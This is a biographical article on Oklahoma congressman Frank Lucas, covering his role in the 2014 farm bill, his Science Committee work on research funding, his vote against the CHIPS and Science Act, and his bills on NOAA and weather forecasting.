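# Frank Lucas: Oklahoma congressman and chair of the House Science Committee

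## From Oklahoma State University to the Agriculture Committee chair

Frank Lucas, a Republican farmer and rancher from Cheyenne, Oklahoma, has represented the western part of his state in the US House of Representatives since May 1994. He led his party on the House Agriculture Committee from 2009 to 2015, the last four years as chair, and on the Science Committee from 2019 to the start of 2025, the last two as chair. Since 2025 he has chaired two smaller panels. Ballotpedia's *Frank Lucas* lists him as chair of the Agriculture subcommittee on conservation, research and biotechnology. The other is a Financial Services panel whose full name, given in House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *The American People Sent a Clear Message to Congress* (2026), is the Task Force on Monetary Policy, Treasury Market Resilience, and Economic Prosperity. In November 2026 he won re-election with 64%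 of the vote, his lowest share in a general election since 2000. His Democratic opponent was Suzie Byrd, a retired business owner who told Frazer (2026), in *Interview with Suzie Byrd*, that she had worked as a reporter for the Enid newspaper. Democrats won the House in the same election, so Lucas will return to the minority in January 2027.

House committees do most of the detailed work on bills. The chair, a member of the majority party, largely decides which bills and hearings a committee takes up, and the ranking member leads the minority party's members. Federal spending usually takes two laws. An authorization creates a program and sets a spending level for it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year, and can provide far less than the authorized amount. Congress can also pass tax and spending measures through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple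 majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The Science Committee writes authorizations, not appropriations. The agencies it oversees include NASA; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities; the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent of the National Weather Service; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.

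### Farming, the state legislature and the 1994 special election

Lucas earned a degree in agricultural economics from Oklahoma State University in 1982 and went home to farm just as land prices were collapsing. In a House speech in the Congressional Record (2013), he explained his interest in farm policy almost entirely through his family's history. His grandparents had lived through the Dust Bowl in Roger Mills County, which had 14,000 people in 1930 and, by his account, in the mid-3,000s when he spoke. One grandfather cosigned Lucas's first farm lease and bank loan, and believed until he died that the Depression was coming back. Lucas's father, who had lived through the drought of the 1950s, was convinced that it would never rain again. Lucas had also watched Vietnam veterans who came home to farm end up at bankruptcy auctions.

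Lucas blamed Washington for much of the misery of the 1930s and the 1980s, which he said came from "policy mistakes" in those decades and the ones before them. Drought also played a part, as his own stories show. But his belief that federal policy was to blame helps explain why he wanted a federal safety net under crop prices while praising "smaller government" in the same speech.

Lucas first ran for the Oklahoma House of Representatives in 1984 and lost by about 2,000 votes. He ran again in 1986 and lost to Bert Russell by fewer than 100. In 1988, with a $2,500 donation from Henry Bellmon, the state's Republican governor, he beat Russell with 56% of the vote. He served in the legislature from January 1989 until he left for Congress.

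Glenn English, the Democrat who held Oklahoma's 6th congressional district, resigned to lobby for rural electric cooperatives. Lucas won the Republican nomination for the special election to replace English, held on May 10, 1994. His Democratic opponent, Dan Webber, was press secretary to US Senator David Boren. According to later accounts, Lucas won by eight percentage points and carried 18 of the district's 24 counties.

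People called it an upset because of the district's history. Democrats had won every general election there from 1976 to 1992 that Akashic's *OK-06 — 1994 U.S. House election* lists, and English had taken 68% in the last of them. The state legislature had also redrawn the district to include poor neighborhoods of Oklahoma City that had never voted Republican. Later that month Republicans took a second Democratic seat, in Kentucky. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Wins Late Rep. Natcher’s Seat in Long-Democratic District* reported that they were quick to treat the two results as a referendum on President Clinton. In November the party won the House for the first time in 40 years.

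Lucas won a full term that November with 70% of the vote, and his narrowest win over a Democrat since then was by 20 points, in 2000. Oklahoma lost a House seat after the 2000 census, and his district became the 3rd, which covers nearly half the state's land. On January 6, 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, he was one of 147 Republicans in Congress who voted against certifying the 2020 presidential election result.

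### The farm bill of 2012–2014

His main work as Agriculture Committee chair was a farm bill, the multi-year law that covers crop support, conservation, farm research and food assistance. In its estimate to Lucas, the Congressional Budget Office (2014) put the cost of the final version at $956 billion over ten years, including $756 billion for nutrition programs, chiefly the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps. Nearly all of this is mandatory spending, which does not need a yearly appropriation, so the arguments were about eligibility rules and payment formulas.

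Putting crop subsidies and food aid into one bill has a political purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is the Farm Bill?* (2014) describes how such a bill can build broad coalitions for policies that might not survive on their own. Rural members get votes for farm programs from urban colleagues who care about food aid, and urban members get rural votes for food aid in return.

That arrangement was already failing in 2012, when the 2008 farm bill was due to expire. Lucas's committee approved a replacement, but House leaders did not bring it to the floor, according to Food Business News' *House rejects farm bill by vote of 234 to 195*. Conservatives were demanding deeper cuts in food stamps, which Democrats opposed. Congress extended the old law for a year.

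Lucas tried again in 2013. On May 15 his committee approved a new bill 36 to 10, with 23 of its 25 Republicans and 13 of its 21 Democrats in favor. The bill ended direct payments, which cost about $5 billion a year and went to farmers and landowners regardless of crop prices or whether they farmed. It replaced them with support that would pay out only when prices or revenues fell. It also cut SNAP by $20.5 billion over ten years, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Rejects Farm Bill*.

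Lucas argued for the bill on June 18. He called it the most reform-minded farm bill in decades and said it would save nearly $40 billion, but he based his argument mostly on the farm crises he had described. "I cannot make it rain," he told the House, but he could try to pass a comprehensive bill that did not repeat the errors of the 1920s and 1970s, with a safety net that worked for farmers and consumers. Collin Peterson of Minnesota, the committee's ranking Democrat, supported him. Peterson said that, apart from some differences over SNAP, he would not have written a very different bill as chair. He described it as a compromise between crops, regions, and urban and rural members.

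Many conservatives thought the compromise cost too much. Food stamp spending had doubled in five years to almost $80 billion a year, and the program was helping to feed one American in seven. The Associated Press' *House Rejects Federal Farm Bill* (2013) reported that many Republicans considered a cut of $2 billion a year inadequate. Some also objected to the farm half of the bill. Paul Ryan of Wisconsin, who chaired the Budget Committee, later complained that crop subsidies still went to "the big guys" and not just to family farms in need. Many of them wanted to separate the two halves. If the coalition protects programs that could not pass alone, members who want to shrink those programs have good reason to seek a separate vote on each.

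Most Democrats opposed the bill for the opposite reason. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts offered an amendment to restore the SNAP money by cutting farm subsidies instead, but the House rejected it 234 to 188, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. McGovern repeatedly argued that there was hunger in every congressional district and that food banks were already at their limit. Opponents of the cuts said as many as two million people could lose their benefits.

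On June 20 the House defeated the bill, 195 to 234. Agri-Pulse's *House rejects five year farm bill* (2013) reports that 171 Republicans and 24 Democrats voted for it, and 62 Republicans and 172 Democrats voted against. A Republican aide said that Democrats had promised 40 votes and that Peterson had told Lucas at the last minute he could not produce them. Peterson blamed two amendments that the House had just adopted. One removed limits on milk production from the new dairy program. The other, by Steve Southerland of Florida, let states require food stamp recipients to work or look for work. In AgWeb's *House Farm Bill Goes Down to Defeat, 195-234*, Peterson said the Southerland amendment alone had lost the bill 15 votes.

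Lucas needed 215 of the 429 votes cast and was 20 short. Forty Democrats instead of 24 would have brought him to 211, and Peterson's 15 to 210, so neither number would have been enough. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *House fails to pass another farm bill* reports that Peterson was unable to deliver 52 Democrats, which would have been enough. The bill could also have passed without any more Democrats if 20 of the 62 Republicans who voted no had supported it.

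House Republican leaders responded by splitting the bill. On July 11 they brought back the farm programs alone, keeping the June amendments and allowing no new ones. Pete Sessions of Texas, who managed the debate for the Republicans, said members' chief concern had been the presence of nutrition policy in an agriculture bill (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2642*, 2013). He denied wanting to marginalize food aid and promised that the House could take it up separately. Democrats did not believe him, and Sanford Bishop of Georgia said the move broke a longstanding partnership between farmers and nutrition programs.

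Lucas went along with the split. He had told the Rules Committee the night before that it was not his first choice, but that he had become convinced it was the way to proceed, according to The Hagstrom Report's *House Rules will return for more debate on farm bill* (2013). Most farm and commodity groups had urged the House not to split the bill, as the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition's *House Passes Partial Farm Bill on Second Try* (2013) noted. The bill passed 216 to 208, with no Democratic votes and 12 Republicans against. On September 19 the House passed a separate nutrition bill, 217 to 210, that cut food aid by $39 billion over ten years, almost twice the cut in the bill it had defeated in June.

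The House then recombined the two bills to negotiate with the Senate, which had kept them together. The Senate had passed its bill 66 to 27 on June 10, with a food-aid cut of about $4 billion. Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, called the farm-only bill "an insult to rural America" but agreed to talks, according to The Hagstrom Report's *House passes farm-program-only farm bill, 216-208* (2013). In October, Peterson proposed in a motion in the Congressional Record that the House accept two Senate positions. The first was to renew SNAP for at least five years, instead of the three in the House bill. The second was to keep the price-support laws of 1938 and 1949 suspended, while the House wanted to repeal them. The final agreement adopted both.

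Negotiators reported that agreement on January 27, 2014. The House approved it two days later by 251 to 166, the Senate followed on February 4 by 68 to 32, and President Obama signed it on February 7. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2014 Farm Bill (P.L. 113-79)* compares the budget office's estimates for the law with those for the bills that each chamber had passed. The main lines are these:

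| Change over ten years, in billions of dollars | House | Senate | Final law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nutrition | −39.0 | −3.9 | −8.0 |
| Farm commodity programs | −18.7 | −17.4 | −14.3 |
| Conservation | −4.8 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| Crop insurance | +8.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 |
| Research | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Net effect on the deficit, all programs | −51.9 | −17.9 | −16.6 |

The final cut to food aid was far closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's, and well under half of the $20.5 billion that conservatives had voted down in June as too little. The split did not get them the larger cut, though they might not have done better by passing the June bill, which would have had to go through the same negotiations. The law also saved less overall than either chamber had proposed. Its backers preferred to cite $23 billion in savings, but The Hagstrom Report's *Farm bill costs $956.4 billion, saves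 $23 billion* (2014) explains that this figure included $6.4 billion from automatic budget cuts that had already taken effect.

Nearly all the SNAP savings came from changing one rule. Some states sent poor households a token heating-aid payment, sometimes of $1, which let them deduct a standard utility cost from their income and so qualify for larger food benefits. The law raised the minimum qualifying payment to $20. Marcia Fudge, an Ohio Democrat who helped negotiate the agreement, said in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2642* (2014) that about 850,000 households were expected to lose some $90 a month, though none would lose SNAP altogether. She defended the change as closing an oversight, and said the negotiators had dropped House provisions that would have ended aid to nearly four million people. Kurt Schrader, an Oregon Democrat, added that states could protect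 their residents by paying the $20. McGovern still voted no. He said the bill would make hunger worse, partly to pay for crop insurance and "sweetheart deals" for rice and peanut growers.

The figures give him some support. Compared with the Senate's bill, the final law cut $4.1 billion more from nutrition and $3.1 billion less from the farm commodity programs. Ending direct payments and two related programs saved $47 billion, but about three-quarters of that went back into new crop supports, disaster aid and crop insurance. The negotiators also dropped a Senate provision to reduce insurance subsidies for high-income farmers. Lucas's claim of reform is accurate for how the government paid farmers, since most support now depended on a loss, but much less so for how much it paid. He had been open about his priorities, telling the House before the final vote that "a farm bill still has to have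 farm in it" because food subsidies are of no use if the shelves are empty.

The long fight did not visibly hurt Lucas at home. In February 2013, the political arm of the Club for Growth, a group that campaigns for lower federal spending, named him as one of the first nine House Republicans for whom it was seeking primary challengers. Lucas campaigned on the farm bill and won his June 2014 primary against two opponents with 83% of the vote.

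Agricultural research gained from the law, though the sums were small. Mandatory research funding had been set at only $111 million over ten years, and the law added $1.145 billion. Of that, $745 million was for research on specialty crops such as fruit and vegetables, $100 million for organic farming and $100 million for training new farmers and ranchers. The remaining $200 million went to establishing the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research, a nonprofit corporation that raises private donations and makes grants to scientists in government, universities and companies. The foundation came from the Senate's bill. The House bill, which Lucas had steered, would have added $760 million for research in total. The Agriculture Department's other research programs remained authorized through 2018 but still depended on annual appropriations.

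## How research policy became his field, and his vote against the CHIPS and Science Act

Lucas joined the House Science Committee in 1999, but he worked mostly on agriculture for the next sixteen years. House Republicans limit a member to six years at the head of a committee, counting years in the minority, and he reached that limit at Agriculture in January 2015. He became vice-chair of the Science Committee that year. On November 30, 2018, after Democrats had won the House, his party made him ranking member, according to the Office of Congressman Frank Lucas' *Lucas Named Ranking Member of Science Committee* (2018). The agencies under the committee then had combined budgets of $42 billion, mainly for research and development.

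### Weather forecasting and the EPA's advisers

Lucas's interest in science policy began with the weather. *Leadership Turnover Gives Science Committee a New Look* (Thomas, 2023) reports that he has often turned to weather on the committee, citing his own farming, his district's dependence on agriculture and its exposure to extreme weather. He gives the same reasons for accepting mainstream climate science. Oklahoma also has a stake in the research because NOAA's severe storms laboratory and the national center that forecasts tornadoes are both in Norman, in the district next to his.

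Lucas sponsored the Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Act, which President Trump signed in April 2017. The American Institute of Physics called it the first comprehensive update of weather policy since 1992. The law, an authorization like most of the committee's laws, required NOAA to give priority to research that improves forecasts and warnings. It set up a program that aimed to predict tornadoes more than an hour ahead; warnings then typically came less than 15 minutes before one struck. It also required forecasts for periods from two weeks to two years ahead, which farmers can use to decide what to plant or how many cattle to keep, and had NOAA test whether it could buy useful data from private satellite companies.

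Lucas's other notable proposal from those years was far more divisive. He wanted to bar anyone with a research grant from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from serving on its Science Advisory Board, the outside scientists who review the evidence behind the agency's decisions. Supporters argued that scientists should not advise an agency that pays for their research. Opponents said the bar would exclude many of the academics who knew the subject best while still allowing scientists from regulated companies to serve. Thomas counts the proposal among the "highly partisan positions" that Lucas has occasionally taken.

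Congress never enacted it, but the Trump administration imposed a similar rule in October 2017. That rule lasted more than two years, until a federal judge in New York threw it out in February 2020. Thomas writes, incorrectly, that the courts quickly reversed it.

### Planned growth or one-time money

As ranking member, Lucas argued for large and steady increases in basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a particular product. In a September 2020 floor speech published by House Science Committee Republicans, he said companies generally will not pay for such work because it is too risky, so the government should make the discoveries and leave industry to turn them into products. He credited basic research at the national laboratories with advances in batteries, carbon capture and nuclear reactors.

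In January 2020, Lucas introduced his own plan, the Securing American Leadership in Science and Technology Act (H.R. 5685). He said it would double funding for the Energy Department's Office of Science, modernize research facilities and help move discoveries from laboratories to companies. The office supports much of the country's research in physics and related fields, and Lucas said it made up more than half of the department's civilian research portfolio. The bill would only have authorized the doubling, and it did not pass.

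Lucas gave the speech in response to H.R. 4447, a Democratic energy bill of about 900 pages. He said Republicans had had no part in writing it and only a week to read it. Some sections had passed his committee with support from both parties, but Democrats had since changed them without consultation. His main objection to the bill's contents was that it put $35 billion into the department's applied energy offices and nothing into the Office of Science. He compared this to spending everything on a better plow when the money could go toward a tractor.

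The comparison overstated his disagreement with the Democrats. Lucas offered three bills that he said the House could pass immediately. One supported research on energy storage, one supported geothermal energy, and one doubled the budget of ARPA-E, an agency that funds risky energy technology. All three dealt largely with applied research. He complained at least as much about how Democrats had written the bill, and about support for wind and solar industries he considered mature, as about basic research. He was right about the politics. The House passed H.R. 4447 and the Senate did not take it up, but that December Congress enacted versions of all three measures he had named.

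He worked more easily with the committee's chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat. They had cosponsored the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and in July 2021 they introduced a bill on engineering biology. When Johnson announced her retirement that November, Lucas said there was no one he would rather have as his counterpart, according to OK Energy Today's *Lucas praises retiring Democratic congresswoman* (2021).

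Their most important joint bill was the NSF for the Future Act, which would have raised the National Science Foundation's budget and created a directorate there to turn research into practical uses. Lucas spoke on the House floor about it and a companion bill for the Energy Department's science programs on June 28, 2021, according to Vote Smart, which tracks politicians' records. The House passed both bills that day with large majorities from both parties.

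Three months later Democrats tried to fund research another way, through the reconciliation bill they planned to use to pass much of President Biden's domestic program, known as Build Back Better. The Science Committee approved its $45.5 billion share on a party-line vote on September 9, 2021. In a statement from the committee's Republicans, Lucas said Democrats were "throwing money at agencies with almost no direction" and abandoning a long-term strategy for a "one-time spending spree."

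One of his amendments would have stopped NSF from using any of the money to set up a new technology directorate. Lucas supported creating a directorate, as his bill with Johnson would have done, but the House and Senate had not agreed on what it should do. He thought that funding it first would weaken the House's negotiating position. He was willing to use one-time money for purposes he agreed with. A second amendment would have moved almost $3 billion of the package to research that the pandemic had interrupted, and a third would have made nuclear, hydrogen and fossil fuel technologies eligible for money for clean-energy demonstration projects.

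His argument has some merit, because a laboratory that hires staff with a one-time sum has to replace that money when it runs out. But the reconciliation package would have provided money, while the bills he preferred only authorized spending. The package, Build Back Better, passed the House that November but failed in the Senate when Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, refused to support it.

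### The House and Senate plans for NSF

The Senate had started with a different goal, which was to compete with China in particular technologies. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic leader, began drafting the Endless Frontier Act in 2019 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Their 2020 version would have put $100 billion over five years into a new NSF technology directorate, for work on a list of fields such as artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing. NSF's whole budget was then about $8 billion a year, so the new directorate's budget would have been more than twice that of the existing agency.

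Johnson and Lucas wanted to expand NSF as a whole, with the directorate a smaller part of it, and to organize the directorate's work more around problems than around a list of technologies. This protected the basic research that NSF already funded. For anyone worried mainly about competition with China, the weakness was that much of the new money would go to fields with no direct bearing on it.

By June 2021, when the Senate passed its plan in a larger bill, the directorate's share had fallen to about $29 billion of NSF's $81 billion over five years. The final law kept the $81 billion total but set aside only $20 billion for the directorate, according to The Hill's *House passes chips and science bill, sending measure to Biden’s desk*. This cut the directorate's share from about 36% to 25% and moved the plan closer to the House's position.

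Both the House and the Senate claimed credit for the final bill. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Statement in Response to Senate Motion to Proceed*, Johnson said most of the bill was bipartisan provisions that began in her committee, and thanked Lucas for his part. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Takes Decisive Action to Advance United States Leadership in Tech Innovation* described it as built on the Senate's bill and largely reflecting agreements among the "four corners," the leaders of both parties on the two chambers' science committees, including Lucas. WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022) provides some evidence of the House's influence. It records that Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who had sponsored the Endless Frontier Act in the House, voted against the final bill partly because its science division "diverges widely" from that proposal.

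The two plans took another year to become one law. In February 2022, House Democrats put the committee's work into a much larger bill, the America COMPETES Act, which passed almost entirely with Democratic votes. Lucas and the Republican leaders of the subcommittees called it "a failure of bipartisanship," according to the House Science Committee. He still joined the negotiations with the Senate. On March 31, he led the House debate on a motion to instruct its negotiators to accept a Senate provision that kept the bill's money from "persons or entities of concern," and the House approved it with votes from both parties. According to House Science Committee Republicans, he said China's leaders were already stealing American discoveries and using them to get ahead.

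The talks stalled that summer. The Senate then wrote a narrower bill around semiconductors and added the research provisions negotiators had agreed on. This became the CHIPS and Science Act, a package of about $280 billion. The act included funding for chip companies and a 25% tax credit for investment in their factories, but the research agencies received mostly authorizations. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Senate Amendment to House Amendment* (2022), Guy Reschenthaler, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the whole bill "just an authorization." Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, corrected him by reading out the $52.7 billion in emergency appropriations for semiconductors.

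### The vote of July 28, 2022

Lucas told News On 6 (2022), an Oklahoma television station, that he had argued for the bill at the Rules Committee on the night of July 27. He said he went to the House floor the next day prepared to support it, but then "the world turned upside down around me."

In June, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell threatened to block the semiconductor bill if Democrats continued with their reconciliation package. About two weeks later, Manchin said he would not support climate spending in that package, which seemed to end the Democrats' plan and made it easier for Republicans to support the semiconductor bill. The Senate passed the bill 64 to 33 on July 27, with 17 Republicans in favor. Within hours, when McConnell could no longer block it, Schumer and Manchin announced that they had agreed on a reconciliation package after all, with $369 billion for climate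 and energy programs.

House Republicans had no comparable leverage over the reconciliation package, but some wanted to retaliate. Kevin Hern of Oklahoma urged colleagues to oppose the semiconductor bill even if they liked it. Party leaders opposed the bill but had said they would not press members on it. Late on July 27, they reversed that decision and sent a notice asking members to vote no, citing the Schumer–Manchin agreement, inflation and spending, according to The Hill's *Why two dozen in House GOP supported CHIPS despite last-minute whip*.

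That put Lucas in an awkward position. The debate rules split the hour equally between the Science Committee's chair and ranking member, so he had to manage the Republican side against a bill he had helped write. He told the House that he was "disgusted by the developments over the last 24 hours." He said he was still proud of the research provisions, but that the tax increases and spending in the other package had "changed the calculus" for a bill that had become tied to it. *24 House Republicans break with leadership, vote with Democrats* (Murray, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) also quotes him as saying that he had to put aside his pride in the committee's work and vote for the interests of Americans and of his district.

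Lucas's stated objection was to a separate bill, while other Republicans objected to the CHIPS and Science Act itself. Kevin McCarthy, the party's leader in the House, called it "corporate welfare." David Schweikert of Arizona argued that the government should fix the tax and regulatory codes instead of trying to guess which technology would win, and he pointed out that chipmakers were already building large plants in his area. Their objections were reasons to oppose the bill from the start, whereas Lucas had been ready to vote for it the night before.

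The bill passed 243 to 187. Twenty-four Republicans voted for it, along with every Democrat except Sara Jacobs of California, who voted "present" and whose grandfather had founded the chip company Qualcomm. Lucas's vote could not have stopped the bill, which would have passed 219 to 211 even if all 24 Republicans had voted no. David Joyce, an Ohio Republican who voted yes, observed that Democrats had enough votes to pass it whatever his party did.

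In a statement issued by House Science Committee Democrats after the vote, Johnson thanked Lucas for his partnership in drafting the provisions he had just voted against. The Association of American Universities also named him as one of four committee leaders who deserved praise for the law.

### His explanation and the case against it

Four days later Lucas gave News On 6 a different account, which had more to do with his own position than with taxes. He said passing the bill was not enough, because someone in the next Congress would have to persuade the appropriators to provide the authorized money, protect the good provisions and oversee the spending. That would be much simpler for him, he said, as chair of the Science Committee. He called this playing the long game, and said "sometimes we all have to pull the rope as a part of the team." He also seemed glad the bill had passed, and said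 its research sections could "carry us for decades."

The reasoning behind the vote is easier to follow than the floor speech. Republicans looked likely to win a majority in November, and the party chooses its committee chairs. Since the bill would pass anyway, a no vote would not hurt the research agencies and might keep Lucas in a position to help them. But this defense depends on enough other members having voted yes, and it assumes that a yes vote would have endangered his chance of becoming chair.

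That is doubtful, because the party did not punish the colleagues whose situation was most like his. Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on Foreign Affairs, voted yes, as did Kay Granger of Texas on Appropriations and Tom Cole of Oklahoma on Rules. All three became chairs of those committees when Republicans took the House in January 2023. Lucas could not have known that in July, though, and his defection would have been more conspicuous because he was managing his party's side of the debate.

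McCaul was as angry with Schumer as Lucas was. He called the timing of the agreement "a grave disservice" that had turned the bill into a political issue. He still voted for the bill because the United States depended on Taiwan for semiconductors, and a Chinese invasion could give Beijing control of the supply. He put Taiwan's share of world production at 90%, which is accurate only for the most advanced chips. He also criticized fellow Republicans for voting no, and said the Chinese Communist Party was lobbying against the bill. Cole, whose district borders Lucas's, said it was not the bill he would have written but was a step toward keeping China "at bay."

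Others objected to the link Lucas had drawn between the two packages. "The text of the bill hasn't changed, has it?" asked Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who kept to his plan to vote yes. John Katko of New York told the House that Republicans could not control the reconciliation package and should decide on the bill in front of them. Two Science Committee Republicans who had negotiated alongside Lucas, Mike Garcia and Young Kim of California, also voted yes.

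At least nine of the 24, including Katko, had less to lose than Lucas because they were retiring or had lost primaries. The 24 also included eight members from Ohio, who had more to gain because Intel planned a large chip factory there.

Lucas also argued that Democrats had broken their word. "There appears to have been a ladies and gentleman's agreement," he told News On 6, that reconciliation would not move if the semiconductor bill did. His word "appears" suggests that he was not sure there had been a deal. Democrats said that no such agreement had existed and that Republicans had invented the connection. The public record is closer to their account. McConnell had made a threat, and Manchin had said what he would not support, but neither amounts to a promise by Schumer. House Democrats had not linked the two bills either, although in 2021 they had held back an infrastructure bill to gain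 support for Build Back Better. Republicans did have good reason to feel misled by Manchin's change of position, and Katko thought Schumer's timing "almost mean-spirited." In *Neal House Floor Remarks on the Senate Amendment to H.R. 4346* (2022), Richard Neal of Massachusetts, the Democratic chair of the tax-writing committee, attributed the opposition to Republicans not getting their way.

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022. News On 6 reported the signing a week early, on the day Congress sent him the bill, according to Congress Docket's timeline. Biden signed the reconciliation package, by then called the Inflation Reduction Act, on August 16. Republicans won the House in November, and Lucas became chair of the Science Committee in January 2023. He planned to focus on making sure the new research money was well spent, according to Roll Call's *At 'fun' House Science,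 Lucas sees CHIPS aid as potential model* (2023).

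## What he sought and achieved as Science chair

At the committee's first meeting of 2023, Lucas welcomed new members to what he called "the fun committee." He told Roll Call that he used the name because the panel could think about research that might pay off 50 or 150 years later. Other committees wrote the tax code and annual budgets, he said, but "we are primarily the research people."

As chair, Lucas wanted to make NOAA an independent agency, update the 2017 weather law, renew the government's quantum research program, pass a new NASA law, coordinate federal drone research and get more research money to places away from the coasts. He also promised close oversight of the CHIPS and Science Act. When he gave up the chair in January 2025, none of the main bills had become law in the form he proposed. The House had passed two of them, on weather and NASA, but the Senate had acted on neither.

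Competition with China was his main justification for the agenda. At his first hearing as chair, he said China was "outspending us, out-publishing us, and out-educating us" in science and engineering doctorates, according to AIP's *Science Committee Examines US Science and Technology Strategy* (2023). The claim about spending was wrong for research as a whole, since the United States still spent more. Several Democrats at the hearing were more interested in climate change, but there was little friction.

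The new ranking member, Zoe Lofgren of California, also wanted the committee to work across party lines. She said she had taken the job largely to advance nuclear fusion, which Lucas also supported. But Lofgren had served on the committee that investigated the January 6 attack and President Trump's part in it, while Lucas had voted that day against certifying the 2020 election result. Thomas found that the other members, despite their widely varying politics, were cooperating in the committee's first months.

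### An independent NOAA

President Nixon created NOAA by executive order in 1970 and put it in the Commerce Department. Congress has never passed an organic act for it, a single law that establishes an agency and defines its work. Lucas said NOAA operated under about 200 separate statutes, which left it with "at times, an ill-defined mission." His bill would have made it an independent agency, like NASA, and given its head 18 months to propose a reorganization. The National Weather Service would have stayed in NOAA, and only the Office of Space Commerce would have remained in Commerce, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Lucas Introduces Bill to Make NOAA an Independent Agency* (2023).

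Three former heads of NOAA supported making it an independent agency at a hearing in April 2023. All had served under Republican presidents; Lucas had looked for a former head from a Democratic administration, but none was available. *Case for Making NOAA an Independent Agency Examined by Science Committee* (Taylor, 2023) details their complaints. Neil Jacobs said that even an email to all staff had to pass through several layers of officials who did not understand the agency's work. Tim Gallaudet said the Commerce Department took NOAA's money for other purposes, particularly the census, and that NOAA had delayed satellite upgrades as a result.

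Democrats wanted to know whether independence would protect NOAA's science from politics. In 2019, after Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, Commerce officials pressed Jacobs to issue a statement that appeared to rebuke the forecasters who had contradicted Trump. Jacobs testified that NOAA had since strengthened its scientific integrity policy but could not enforce it against the Commerce Department. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, replied that politicians can pressure independent agencies too. Later events support Casten, since the Trump administration sought significant cuts for fiscal year 2027 at NASA and NSF, both independent, as well as at NOAA, according to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026). Jacobs's narrower point still holds, because an independent NOAA would have had fewer political appointees above it.

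Lofgren had a more practical worry, that an independent NOAA would have to compete for money with the larger NASA and NSF. Within the Commerce Department, its budget of about $6 billion was roughly half the total. Others objected to particular provisions. Axios' *Pushback on NOAA independence* (2023) reports that Oceana, a marine conservation group, thought the draft gave NOAA's head "vast authority to reorganize the agency" with almost no guidance. A federal employees' union wanted explicit civil-service protections, which Lucas's staff were willing to consider. The draft also called for a study of moving NOAA's marine protection work to the Interior Department, which manages offshore energy development. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, planned a rival bill that would keep NOAA where it was.

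Lucas introduced his bill that June with 13 cosponsors, all Republicans on his committee. The committee never voted on it. Lucas set the committee's schedule and could probably have passed the bill there with Republican votes alone, so he may have decided that doing so was pointless without support from Democrats, who controlled the Senate. In March 2025, *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)* (Lipiec 2025), a Congressional Research Service overview of the agency, still listed NOAA's place in the government as an open question for Congress.

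### The weather law

Lucas did much better with his bill to update his 2017 weather law. He introduced it in October 2023, and his committee approved it unanimously two weeks later. It would have set budget targets for NOAA's weather research and started new programs on radar, coastal flooding, aviation weather and atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the West Coast. It would have expanded NOAA's purchases of private weather data and improved long-range forecasts for farmers. According to the House Science Committee's *House Passes Weather Act Reauthorization*, the bill included provisions from 20 other bills, which gave many members a reason to support it.

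The House passed the weather research bill 394 to 19 on April 29, 2024. Taylor (2024) noted in *Major Weather Research Bill Heads to Senate* that the Senate had no equivalent bill at the time. Senators introduced one only on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), about two weeks before that Congress ended and all unfinished bills expired.

Lucas and Lofgren tried again in 2025, and the committee approved their new version unanimously that September despite some disagreements. The bill left out a program on the health risks of extreme heat that had been in a version introduced in June. Democrats offered an amendment to authorize NOAA's heat-health system, then withdrew it to keep negotiating. Republicans used their majority to strike a reference to "communities of color," low-income and rural communities, and Indian tribes, according to *House Science Committee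 Advances Weather Research Bill* (Zhang, 2025).

The bill's supporters also had to contend with cuts at NOAA. The National Weather Service had reportedly lost more than 550 employees since Trump returned to office, though it later got permission to hire 450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Weather Act Reauthorization Act of 2025 (H.R. 3816 and H.R. 5089)* (2025). Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, voted for the bill but said the staff cuts "threatened the very foundation of our weather infrastructure." The administration also proposed to abolish the NOAA office that does most of the research the bill would authorize, but no one mentioned this at the committee's session.

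On November 10, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed its own version, written by Cantwell and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The nearly 400-page bill includes a new national radar network by 2037. It would also require a five-year staffing plan and protect some forecasting jobs from hiring freezes, but it would not restore the jobs already cut. Skinner (2026), in *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal*, reports an estimated cost of $2.9 billion from 2027 through 2031, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Negotiators from both chambers had agreed on the text, and the Senate committee expected the House to pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. Gerard (2026), in *Senate unanimously passes the Weather Act reauthorization bill*, was more cautious because the previous bill had died at the same stage of the last Congress. If the House passes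 it, Lucas will have got most of what he wanted on weather two years after leaving the chair.

### Quantum research, NASA and drones

The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 organized federal research on computers, sensors and communications that exploit the behavior of matter at the smallest scales. It expired in September 2023. Lucas's renewal, introduced that November, would have expanded the program beyond basic research to include training workers, getting products to market, and combining quantum computing with AI. The committee adopted 19 amendments and approved the bill unanimously.

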